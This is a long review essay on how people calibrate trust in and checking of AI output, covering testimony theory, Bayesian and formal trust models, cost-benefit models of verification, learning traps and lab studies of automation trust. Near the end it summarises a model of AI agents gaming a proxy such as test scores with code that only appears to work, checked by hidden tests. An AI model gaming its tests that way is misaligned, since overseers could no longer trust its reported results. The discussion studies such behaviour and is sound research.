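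Written answers pose the opposite problem, since they may give no sign of trustworthiness, yet people form impressions of it anyway. Everett and colleagues report that people judge character from minimal cues, often automatically, and do the same with AI systems that they treat as social beings. A user who monitors a chatbot as she would a person might therefore be reassured by features that are unrelated to accuracy.

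A user could ask the system how sure it is. But *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that the confidence a model reports is not a reliable indicator of its degrees of belief, if it has any. The reported number might still track how often the answers are right, but the user would need a record of past answers to know that.

With some effort, a user can find better signs of whether an answer is reliable. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites evidence that seemingly irrelevant features of the context can change a model's judgement. If a user rewords her question and gets a conflicting answer, she knows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which. Getting the same answer twice is weaker evidence, because a system can repeat a mistake. She can also follow a citation and see whether the source supports the claim. A chatbot user mostly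 has to stop to make such checks, whereas Fricker's hearer could monitor a speaker while listening.

### Testimony, instrument reading or a third kind of source

All of this treats a chatbot's output as testimony, which most theories of testimony do not allow. Freiman finds three assumptions behind the exclusion: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust. Lackey writes that testimonial beliefs come from persons, although her definition of testimony might seem more generous, because it counts an act of communication as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information. Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a traveller who learns they are automated has no less reason to believe them.

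Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, defend excluding machines from testimony with an argument from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Asserting something is an action for which others can hold the speaker responsible. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything, so machines cannot assert and therefore cannot testify. They compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, because the squawk is reliably correlated with red things. But the parrot is working as a measuring instrument and is not telling her anything.

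On this view, AI output gives people a reason to believe something only when a human vouches for it. The person who vouches remains answerable and cannot blame the machine. They do not need to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found it reliable over time. The analyst fits this description rather well, since she vouches for a summary when she sends it to a client, and her weekly checks are a large part of what entitles her to do so.

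Other philosophers think that neither category fits. An earlier paper by Freiman, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), argues that the idea of an instrument reading suits signs and indicators better than sentences. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". Output belongs to it if it states or implies a proposition, an AI generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and the person receiving it experiences it much as she would a human's statement. On this view, the people and institutions behind the system remain responsible for the output. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends a related notion of "technological testimony". *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that language models inherit the products of human testimony without its standing. It predicts that training will preserve the general features of how people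 testify more consistently than information about who said something, where it came from, or what counted against it. If so, chatbots will sound like informed speakers, but their users will lack much of the information that Fricker's hearer would want about a speaker.

People already treat AI output as testimony in many areas. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) points out that they assess it for truth, challenge it, and cite it as a source. This behavior doesn't settle whether they are entitled to treat it as testimony.

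Whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony affects how a user can justify relying on it. If it isn't testimony, a presumptive right to believe testimony doesn't apply, and she must justify her reliance as she would with a gauge, by knowing its record and the range in which it works. Unlike an ordinary gauge, a chatbot answers questions on any subject and has no marked range. The classification also affects who is to blame for an error, because a chatbot can't be held responsible for a false statement as a human witness can.

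People may be able to learn from an AI even if it knows nothing. Some philosophers hold that a speaker can pass on only knowledge that she has herself, in which case chatbots that know nothing could not pass knowledge on to their users. Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution and teaches them accurately without believing them. Her pupils seem to come to know that humans evolved. If they do, a source can pass on knowledge without believing it, though the pupils still depend on the textbooks being right.

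Whether an AI is classified as an instrument or a witness does not determine how much weight its answer deserves. Other things being equal, a 90% reliable instrument and a 90% reliable witness should change a listener's confidence by the same amount.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

How much an AI system's word should change a listener's confidence depends partly on what the listener already thinks. Suppose a user is 60% confident that a claim is true, and an AI system says it is false. The system is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions like this one, whether the true answer is yes or no, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. Out of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 40 are false. The system calls 6 of the true claims and 36 of the false ones false. So of the 42 claims it calls false, 6 are true, and the user's confidence should fall to 6/42, or about 14%. If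 the system is right only 70% of the time, it calls 18 true claims and 28 false ones false, and the user's confidence should fall to 18/46, or about 39%.

She could not tell which of these applies from the word "trust" alone. Dormandy's *Introduction* (2020) to a volume on trust and knowledge notes that some philosophers think trusting someone requires only believing they are slightly more likely than not to do what you rely on them to do. An AI system that is right 51% of the time would meet this standard, and its disagreement should lower the user's confidence from 60% to 59%.

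An AI's word is evidence for a claim only if the system is more likely to endorse the claim when it is true than when it is false. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 90% of the claims in some field are false, a system that always answers "false" is right 90% of the time, but its answers give no reason to change one's mind about any of the claims.

This calculation combines the system's answer with the user's own reasons. Some philosophers think her own reasons should not count when the source is an authority. Joseph Raz argued that the directives of a legitimate authority replace a person's own reasons about what to do, rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea, called preemption, to belief, and Arnon Keren has defended a version of it. A user who followed the rule would set aside her 60% and adopt the confidence that the system's record alone supports.

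| User's confidence before | AI's accuracy | After weighing its "false" | After replacing own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 14% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 39% | 30% |
| 60% | 51% | 59% | 49% |
| 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |

The usual argument for replacement appeals to the authority's track record. In the first row, a user who sticks to her own opinion whenever the system disagrees would be wrong in 36 out of 42 cases. If she overrules the system only sometimes, but can't tell when it is wrong, she still does worse than if she always deferred. This is a good reason not to overrule a better source on a hunch. But a user who weighs correctly would also side with the system in the first row, so the track record is no reason to prefer replacement to weighing.

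The two rules give very different results in the last row. A person who is rightly 99% confident of something, such as her own date of birth, would be foolish to drop to 10% because a generally reliable system disagreed. Defenders of preemption can answer that the rule covers only authorities, who know more than the hearer about the matter, and that the system is not an authority on her date of birth. This is fair, but it means she must first compare the system's reliability with her own on each question, using the same reasons that the rule then requires her to set aside.

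Lackey objects that preemption leaves people with no grounds for rejecting an authority's outrageous claims. If an otherwise reliable pastor says that women are inferior to men, a parishioner whose own reasons no longer count has no basis for disagreeing. An AI system with an excellent record might likewise recommend ten times the usual dose of a drug. A nurse who weighs the recommendation against what she knows will check it, but under preemption her own knowledge no longer counts, so the strangeness of the answer gives her no reason to check.

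On Lackey's alternative, which Katherine Dormandy also defends, the hearer adds an authority's word to her other reasons as a very strong one. This suits partial trust much better than replacement, which allows trust to be limited by domain but leaves no room within the domain for noticing that an answer looks wrong. When people weigh reasons, however, they may count their own opinion for too much or count the same evidence twice. If the user got her 60% from an article that the system also drew on, the two opinions are not independent and the calculation above no longer holds.

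### Total trust, and trust about some questions only

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) develops a mathematical account of deference that falls between copying an expert and merely noting the expert's opinion. Under the simplest formal rule, Reflection, you adopt the expert's probabilities as soon as you learn them. This rule fails when the expert is modest, meaning not certain that its own opinions deserve deference. Suppose the expert is 70% confident that they do. When you assume that they do, you must be 100% confident of it, so you cannot match the expert's 70%.

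A popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This is too weak. If you think two possibilities are equally likely, and a supposed expert always gives 80% to the false one, you can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that every bet placed on this expert's advice would lose.

Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They prove this equivalent to a condition they call total trust. It requires that, for any quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and any threshold t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate becomes at least t. In symbols, E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, where E_π is your estimate and E is the expert's. Total trust is also equivalent to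 expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

In this form, total trust covers every subject, and few experts deserve that. Dorst and colleagues limit it by applying the condition only to quantities that the answer to a particular question settles. You can then totally trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather and ignore her views on whether to throw out your old bananas without being inconsistent, because the condition for one question doesn't constrain unrelated ones. They also prove that the limited condition doesn't imply Reflection on the same question, by giving an explicit set of probabilities that satisfies the first but not the second.

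*Local Trust*, a post about this work on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster called Alice, whose confidence in rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Before hearing from her, you think the chance of rain is 40%. You think she is slightly overconfident, so when she says 75%, you settle on 70%, though when she says 100%, you become certain. If you learn only that she is at least 75% confident, your probability becomes 75%, because one in six of those forecasts is 100% and you treat the other five as 70%. You therefore meet the condition for total trust about rain, and would rather bet with her numbers than with your original 40%. But your best estimate still combines her forecast with what you know about her, so even a source you consider better than yourself in every respect doesn't have to replace your own judgement.

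"Total trust" is compatible with partial trust, because the analyst could have it in her system and still check the system's work. The condition compares the system's estimates with the opinion she holds before reading the contract. She may well prefer the system's reading to her own guess and, when a check is worth the effort, her own careful reading to both.

Trust limited to certain subjects is harder to apply than to define, because many decisions depend on more than one subject. Suppose an AI system writes a script that calculates late fees under a contract. The fees are right only if the code works and the rule it applies matches the contract's clause on late payment. An analyst who defers to the system about code but not about contracts can trust that the script applies its rule correctly, but she still has to read the clause to check that the rule is right.

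### The novice's problem

The calculations above assumed that the system's accuracy was known. The analyst can estimate it by checking summaries against the contracts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a foreign country's tax law usually does so because she doesn't know it, so she can't judge the answer. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* observes that people must choose which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on, just as they must choose among human experts.

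Alvin Goldman examined the human version of this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). A novice who cannot assess what experts say has to use indirect evidence, and Goldman discussed five kinds: how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests or biases might sway them, and how often they have been right before.

Several kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge an expert are weaker for AI. A novice can infer little from a language model's skill in argument, because the model can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Goldman warned that agreement adds nothing when the second expert merely echoes the first, and two models trained on much the same text may share their mistakes. Test scores resemble credentials, but they measure performance on questions that may not be much like the novice's. The developer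 also has an obvious interest in being believed.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence of whom to trust. People who know no astronomy cannot assess the reasoning behind a predicted eclipse, but they can see whether it happens. AI systems give novices some evidence like this, for instance when a script runs or a suggested repair stops a leak. The foreign taxpayer may get none for years, and even a good record on leaking taps is weak evidence that an AI's tax advice is right.

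Until the novice has better evidence of the system's reliability, she can use a range of estimates. Suppose she is 60% confident in a claim and knows only that the system is equally likely to be 70% or 90% reliable on such questions. If the system labels the claim false, her confidence should fall to about 27%. It should fall less if the system might be no better than a coin toss.

The novice can also rely on someone who can judge the answers, such as an accountant who has tested the system on real tax returns. Sparrow and Flenady think most reliance on machines already works this way, with a human vouching for the machine at some earlier point. The novice then has to decide which accountant to believe. This is Goldman's original problem, which is somewhat easier because an accountant can explain how she tested the system and has a reputation to lose.

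## Mathematical models of when a middle level of checking holds

Whether the analyst should check a result depends on four numbers: how often results of that kind are wrong, how often a check catches an error, how much an uncaught error costs, and how much the check costs. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and an error that reaches a client costs 120 minutes of extra work. On average, a check pays for itself when

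error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking.

If 5% of the results are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 120 = 5.4 minutes on average, which is more time than it takes. If 2% are wrong, it saves 2.16 minutes, which is less than it takes.

When all 100 results are alike, the rule gives the same answer for each of them. The hundredth check saves as much time as the first, so if 20 checks are worth making, all 100 are. The analyst's policy of checking one result in five is therefore never the best one. If 5% of the results are wrong, checking all of them saves her a net 240 minutes a week, while checking 20 saves only 48. If 2% are wrong, checking all of them takes 84 minutes more than it saves and checking 20 takes 17 minutes more, so checking none is best.

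The threshold is an error rate of about 2.8%. If a new version of the system cut errors from 3% to 2.5%, she would have good reason to go from checking everything to checking nothing. She would be adjusting to the lower error rate, even if it looked like complacency to her manager.

### What restores a middle

Errors do more damage in some tasks than in others. Suppose that 2% of results are wrong, and that an error loses the analyst 300 minutes in a fifth of the tasks and 30 minutes in the rest. A check then saves an average of 5.4 minutes on a high-stakes result and about half a minute on any other, so she should check the 20 high-stakes results and leave the other 80. She would miss this if she used the average loss across all tasks, 84 minutes, because a check would then seem to save only 1.5 minutes and no result would seem worth checking.

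Visible differences in risk work the same way. Suppose a fifth of the results look odd, and 15% of those are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but if every error loses 120 minutes, only the odd-looking results are worth checking. This depends on errors looking odd, and errors in a fluent summary may not.

The detection rate matters as much as the error rate. If the analyst catches only 45% of errors instead of 90%, then at a 5% error rate a check saves 2.7 minutes on average, which is less than it takes. So a person who is bad at finding errors has less reason to look for them. If long use of AI weakens the abilities that checking requires, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, giving up checks could become sensible even though the system has not improved. Checking more would waste such a person's time unless she also got better or quicker at it.

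Tiredness can also make a middle level of checking best. If 5% of outputs contain errors and each missed error loses 120 minutes, a three-minute check saves as much time as it takes, on average, when the analyst catches 50% of errors. If she starts the week catching 90% and loses one percentage point with each check, she should stop after about 40 checks. A time limit has a similar effect. If she has only an hour a week for checking, she can make 20 checks, even if all 100 would be worthwhile.

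The models above treat a check as a fixed procedure, but people can check more or less thoroughly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much of her work to hand to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying its output. More effort catches more errors, but each additional unit of effort catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. The worker may therefore do best by checking each output with moderate care.

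A worker's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so no middle share is best. She does best to do everything by hand, delegate everything unchecked, or delegate everything and verify it with some fixed effort. A tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one of these options to another.

The paper's illustrative numbers show how abrupt this is. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checks lowers her expected payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 but saves her the effort of doing the task. Suppose she checks too poorly for verification to be worthwhile. If her effort costs 1.3 per task, she does everything by hand, and if it costs 1.5, she delegates everything and gains 0.1 per task. Her employer has more at stake (26 instead of 14) and bears only 30% of her effort cost, so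 it loses about 2.15 on each task she delegates.

A better AI can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, a worker who delegates without checking loses only 0.7. A worker whose effort counts as a loss of 1 per task then stops working by hand, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues recover partial delegation by adding a cost that grows with the square of the share of tasks delegated, so each further task a worker hands over adds more cost than the last. This might be realistic if, for example, people who delegate heavily lose touch with their work, but someone would have to show that the cost exists and grows this way.

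A numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) also relies on a verification cost that grows with the square of effort. Verification effort levels off at about 2 on the model's scale, where fewer than 2% of answers contain fabrications. In this example, once users with a lot to lose from a wrong answer make up more than about a quarter of the market, paying for a more accurate model does more good than verifying a cheaper one more carefully.

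### Two learning traps

These calculations assume that the user knows the error rate. In practice she has to learn it, and her actions affect what she can learn.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a new user starts out thinking it is right about 80% of the time. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent such an estimate. Beta(4,1) gives her initial opinion the weight of four successes and one failure, so her estimate is 4/5. Each success she sees adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. She stops using the system if her estimate falls below 70%, and stops checking it if her estimate reaches 95%. Until either happens, she checks every result, and for simplicity her checks are always accurate.

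The first result has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is, her distribution becomes Beta(4,2), her estimate falls to 67%, and she quits. The first 15 results have a 21% chance (0.9^15) of all being right. If they are, her distribution becomes Beta(19,1), her estimate rises to 95%, and she stops checking. In either case her estimate is wrong and she no longer gets the evidence that would correct it, because she either sees no more results or doesn't learn which ones are wrong.

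She can also reach either trap more slowly. Two failures in the first four uses would make her quit, and one failure among 35 results could still let her stop checking. Counting every route, about 14% of such users eventually quit and about 27% eventually stop checking. The other 59% go on checking, and their estimates settle near 90%. All of them use the same system and start with the same opinion, so their outcomes differ only by chance.

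Stopping checks at an estimated accuracy of 95% would be reasonable if the estimate were right. If a check takes 3 minutes and always works, and an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, checking breaks even at a 5% error rate. But the real error rate is 10%, so each check the user skips would have saved 6 minutes on average, twice as long as the check takes.

Imperfect checks make this trap more likely, because an error she misses looks like a success. With perfect checks, the chance that the first 15 results all seem right is 21%. It rises to 24% if her checks catch 90% of errors, and to 50% if they catch 45%. A poor checker has less to gain from each check and is more likely to conclude that the system doesn't need checking.

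Quitting too early is an example of what Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on any stove lid, even a cold one. People and organisations tend to repeat what has worked, which biases them against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new and risky ones. On this account, an office could abandon an AI system after one bad week without being timid or hostile to technology. Denrell later used the same mechanism to explain risk aversion and discrimination.

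The hot stove effect usually makes only underestimates persist. Someone who overrates a restaurant goes back and finds out, but someone who underrates it stays away and doesn't learn otherwise. With an AI system, overestimates can persist too, because someone who uses it heavily without checking its output may not discover its errors.

Denrell and March show that when people adapt slowly or remember the past less reliably, they are less prone to the hot stove effect and try more new and risky options, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad. Suppose the new user quits only when her estimate falls below 60%. She then keeps using the system even if it fails on first use. But if the system were right only half the time, she would have a 25% chance of leaving it within two uses, instead of 50%.

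Users who have stopped checking may still start again, because some errors come to light without a check. But users can easily misread this evidence. Suppose one error in five leads to a complaint from a client. An analyst who has stopped checking a system that is right 90% of the time hears about two errors in every 100 results, and may conclude that it is right 98% of the time. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a user of AI-generated content who has a limited budget of effort for checking. When the simulated user accepts an item unchecked, it gives the apparent outcome less weight than a verified one. This slows the growth of false confidence, but a long run of unchecked apparent successes would still raise its estimate of the system's reliability.

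Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, describes a setting in which the trap does not close. People judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI assistant's verdict in front of them, and after each claim they receive a correct explanation from another source. They are less likely to check the evidence as the assistant comes to seem more reliable. Their estimate of its reliability is

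(κ × stated reliability + verdicts that proved right) / (κ + verdicts seen),

where κ is the number of observed verdicts that the initial statement is worth. The new user above has the same formula, with κ = 5 and a stated reliability of 80%. The difference is that Trattner's learners find out whether the assistant was right even when they did not check, so their estimates keep moving toward the truth. A classroom can supply such explanations, but the analyst receives nothing similar for her contract summaries. Trattner notes that the paper's simulations are not an empirical validation of the theory.

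The analyst can stay out of the trap by continuing to make a few random checks, even though they take more time than they save. At 2% errors and a 120-minute loss, each check takes 0.84 minutes more than it saves on average, so ten checks a week lose her 8.4 minutes. If a bad update then raised the error rate to 10%, she would find about one error a week instead of one every five or six weeks. Each week she failed to notice the change, she would lose about 700 minutes that checking everything would have saved. This is a good reason to keep a low but permanent checking rate even when all the tasks are alike. The right rate depends on how often the system gets worse without warning.

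### Models of how trust changes

The new user in the traps example updates her estimate by a fixed rule and acts on it exactly. Psychologists and engineers have modeled how operators' trust in machinery actually changes, and their models behave differently from this example.

In 1992, Lee and Moray published a model of the trust that people placed in a simulated pasteurisation plant with pumps that sometimes failed. It was a time-series model, in which trust after each trial depended on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and any pump fault. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, use a simpler equation of the same kind:

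new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief about the machine's ability, plus random noise.

Earlier research on similar tasks had found that *s* = 0.5 fitted well. With that value, if an operator's belief about the machine's ability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, her trust then falls to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 on successive steps. Researchers call this gradual adjustment the inertia of trust. As long as her belief stays at 0.5, her trust moves toward 0.5 from any starting point, apart from the noise, so a middle level of trust is a stable equilibrium in this model.

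A middle level of reliance is not stable. The operators whose behaviour Gao and Lee modelled mostly spent either all or none of a trial under automatic control. Gao and Lee explained this with decision field theory, a model in which people build up a preference over time and act when it crosses a threshold. The operator's preference is her trust in the automation minus her confidence in her own control. She switches the automation on when this difference rises above a threshold, switches it off when the difference falls below minus that threshold, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

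Gao and Lee used a threshold of 0.27 for their data. An operator whose trust exceeds her self-confidence by 0.1 might therefore be using the automation or not, depending on whether she was using it before. Each state persists through small disturbances, so moderate trust can support either stable use or stable non-use, but neither is partial use.

Gao and Lee also simulated automation that fails and later recovers. Operators switch to manual control when it fails. If they can see how well the automation would be doing while it is off, they return to it fairly soon. If they can judge it only by using it, they return more slowly, consistent with the hot stove effect. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but not in others.

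Operators who have stopped using the automation can return to it in one way. When they receive no information about it, their belief drifts back toward its starting value. With one parameter value that Gao and Lee tried, the gap between the two shrinks by 2% at each step, so it halves in about 35 steps. An operator who was optimistic at first may then try the automation again. Denrell and March make a similar point about unreliable memory, which is that forgetting a bad experience can be useful.

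*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) models a person's trust at any moment with a Beta distribution. The model is based on three regularities: trust depends on its level a moment ago, failures change it more than successes do, and an average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same automation.

In a model like this, trust can settle at a middle level, but that level may differ from the system's true reliability. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and each failure counts as much as three successes. Trust then moves toward 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If each failure counts as much as four successes, trust moves toward 69%. In that case, a user who quits when her trust falls below 70% would eventually give up the system, unless an early run of successes led her to stop checking first.

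A Beta estimate also becomes harder to move as evidence accumulates. After 200 results, 180 of them right, a user's estimate is about 90%. If the system then deteriorates and gets only 30 of the next 50 right, her estimate is still 84%. In Lee and Moray's kind of model, old evidence loses weight at a constant rate, so a long record of success does not slow the response to new failures. The two kinds of model can fit a short experiment about equally well but predict different reactions from an experienced user when an update makes the system worse.

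Another approach treats trust as either high or low. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, modelled people supervising a robot that picked objects off shelves. The probability of switching between high and low trust depended on the robot's performance and the difficulty of the task. Most people were more likely to step in when their trust was low. If a person's trust moved from low to high with a probability of 20% per trial and back with a probability of 10%, it would be high two-thirds of the time. She would not get stuck in either state, and her reliance averaged over a month would look like a steady middle level, though it was never at that level on any trial.

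A model can also settle because its builders required it to. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tracked the trust, perceived risk and mental workload of 16 people in a driving simulator, and fitted separate equations to each person. They allowed only parameter values at which each of these states would settle if road conditions stayed the same, so the fitted models can show how quickly a driver's trust would settle but are not evidence that it would.

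### Inspection games

In all of these models, the system is equally reliable whether or not anyone is checking it. A different kind of middle level of checking arises when the inspected party reacts to inspection. Game theorists study this case in inspection games.

Suppose the analyst sends her contracts to a freelancer instead of an AI. The freelancer saves 20 minutes by skimming a contract, but loses 100 minutes' worth of pay if she catches him. A check takes her 3 minutes and always reveals skimming, while each skimmed contract she doesn't catch loses her 60 minutes. If she checks less than 20% of his work, he gains by skimming everything, so she should check more. If she checks more than 20%, he never skims, so her checks are wasted and she should check less. Checking saves her time on average only if he skims more than 5% of the contracts.

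In the only equilibrium, she checks 20% and he skims 5%, both at random. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Her checking rate depends entirely on his payoffs, so if her checks became half as expensive, she would still check 20%, but he would skim only 2.5%.

This justification for checking one result in five does not carry over to most uses of AI. A language model that summarises contracts has a 5% error rate however often the analyst checks it, so the threshold rule applies again and favours checking everything or nothing.

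A mixed equilibrium is also not necessarily stable, in that people may not return to it after a disturbance. In some common models of learning, their behavior cycles. She checks less, he starts skimming, she checks more, he becomes careful, and she checks less again.

### Repeated games with occasional checks

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied occasional checking in a repeated game. Two players meet for about 50 rounds and can each cooperate or defect in every round. For example, an online sales assistant cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing more expensive ones. The tit-for-tat strategy copies the partner's last move, which requires checking every round. Han and colleagues added a trusting strategy that starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner has cooperated three times, the strategy checks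 only with some fixed probability, and it returns to tit-for-tat if it catches a defection.

In the standard case, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, each check reduces the checker's payoff by 0.25, and the trusting player checks with a probability of 25%. Over 50 rounds, she makes about 15 checks, which reduce her payoff by about 3.7, while tit-for-tat checks every round and loses 12.5. The danger is a partner who cooperates until she trusts him and then defects. She suffers about four defections before she catches him if her checking probability is 25%, and about 18 if it is 5%.

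Han and colleagues simulated populations in which players imitate those who do well. When checking lowered a player's payoff, the trusting strategy was most common at an intermediate checking rate. More frequent checks lowered the payoff too much, and less frequent checks left players open to exploitation by partners who cooperate only until they are trusted. In short relationships with very high stakes, the trusting strategy almost disappeared because a single well-timed betrayal gained so much. It could survive at higher stakes when relationships were longer.

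This is one of the clearest arguments that a middle level of checking can last, but it is about whether a strategy succeeds in a population. Each trusting player's checking rate is a fixed part of her strategy, so she can switch to another strategy, but her rate can't slip from 25% to 15% because checking is tedious. The model is therefore of little use for understanding that kind of drift. It also assumes that a check always reveals what the partner did.

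*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to other games and let players make mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection provokes retaliation and ends their cooperation. A player who checks only occasionally will probably miss the accident, so cooperation continues. Checking less can therefore help by preventing an overreaction.

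This advantage only partly carries over to AI. Missing an early error could stop a new user from abandoning a system that is right 90% of the time. But if the user overlooks a wrong figure, the client still receives it. The user would do better to notice the error and not overreact.

In AI, the responsive party may be the developer rather than the model. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly decide whether to adopt and monitor a system, and developers who decide whether to pay for making it safe. Some users adopt the system without ever checking it. Others monitor it every round, then switch to occasional checks after a run of safe behaviour. A third group stops using the system after a run of unsafe behaviour, but still checks it occasionally and reconsiders if it has improved. Those occasional checks would let them escape the hot stove trap.

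In an example based on the model's payoffs, a developer earns 4 from each round in which someone uses its system, safety costs it 1 per round, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5 per round, and the relationship lasts 50 rounds. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 per round and a safe one earns 3. If users check and leave after the first unsafe round, the unsafe developer averages only 0.07 per round, so safety becomes more profitable.

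But once developers are safe, a user who never checks does better than one who checks, because she gets the same benefit without the cost of checking. If enough users stop checking, developers again do better by being unsafe. A penalty of 1.5 would prevent this, since an unsafe developer would then earn only 2.5 even from users who never check.

Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The third occurs when developers lose more in penalties than they save by skimping on safety, and when checks are easy enough for users to keep making a few. This result supports some checking across the whole population of users, but it gives the analyst little reason to do her share, because one person's 20 checks a week hardly affect a developer with millions of customers.

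An AI agent can also be the party that responds to checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models agents that pursue a proxy, such as a test score, instead of what the firm needs. Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for code that only appears to work. More verification reduces the capacity that agents divert to the proxy, but its cost grows with the square of its intensity, so a firm may well stop at a moderate level. The model also implies that firms could do some good by shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Agents would divert less, and useful output would stay about the same because better control would make up for the lost capacity. These results depend on the agent's behaviour changing with its incentives, so they do not apply to a finished model that a user's checks cannot influence.

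### What the models need measured

All of these results depend on numbers that are hard to measure. The analyst can estimate the system's error rate from her checks only if she knows how many errors they miss, and to measure that, someone would have to give her results with known errors. If 5% of results are wrong and each missed error loses 120 minutes, she should check everything if she catches 90% of errors and nothing if she catches 45%. She may not know which of these rates is closer to her own.

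Huang and colleagues show how fragile an estimate of the detection rate can be. They took one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays and counted a reading as correct if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was correct on 44.7% of the X-rays, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. From these figures they calculated that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors.

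The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate depends on a net difference of one X-ray. One more success would have doubled the estimate, and one fewer would have made it zero. The model also assumes that a clinician never overrules the AI when the AI is right, so it would count any such mistake as a failure to detect errors. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

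The fit of Gao and Lee's model depends heavily on the threshold for switching. With their chosen value, the model accounted for 79% of the variation in one experimental condition. This fell to 6% with a threshold of zero, because simulated operators switched back and forth constantly, and to 4% with a threshold of 0.7, because they never changed their first choice. Gao and Lee chose the value partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the threshold would have to be estimated again for someone using a chatbot.

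Drift depends most on how much a person's checking falls after each success, which researchers can't find by calculation. In the traps example, checking stays the same until the fifteenth success and then drops to zero, but this pattern is an assumption. To measure the fall, researchers need to watch people use a system many times and know each time whether the system was right and whether the person checked.

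## Laboratory experiments with automated systems

Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have watched people use imperfect automation over repeated trials. Most of these researchers used simulated factories, cockpits and cars, where they could control when the automation failed. Many people believe that trust in AI builds slowly and collapses quickly, and that people stop watching a system that works well. Both beliefs come largely from these experiments. If both are true, the analyst could easily fall into either learning trap, giving up the system or no longer checking it.

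### Trust in a simulated dairy

Several of the early experiments used a simulated milk-pasteurising plant. The operator had to heat raw milk to between 70 and 85 °C. Colder milk went through the plant again, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. The operator could run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray gave operators pumps and displays with various faults. The operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work by hand when they did not. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even when it did not affect the plant's output.

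Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment followed trust over a longer period. Yang and colleagues report that participants completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each. Pump faults appeared on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gently while the pump worked and fell sharply at each fault. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a similar plant. In the first, both brief and continuing faults affected trust for several trials. In the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, which agrees with Muir and Moray's finding on monitoring.

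Later work supports some of these findings better than others. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulated dairy and repeated the experiment twice in Japan, with 12 students each time. Muir and Moray had concluded that trust is based first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and then on its predictability. In both replications, dependability was the best predictor of trust from the start. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the published replication as failed.

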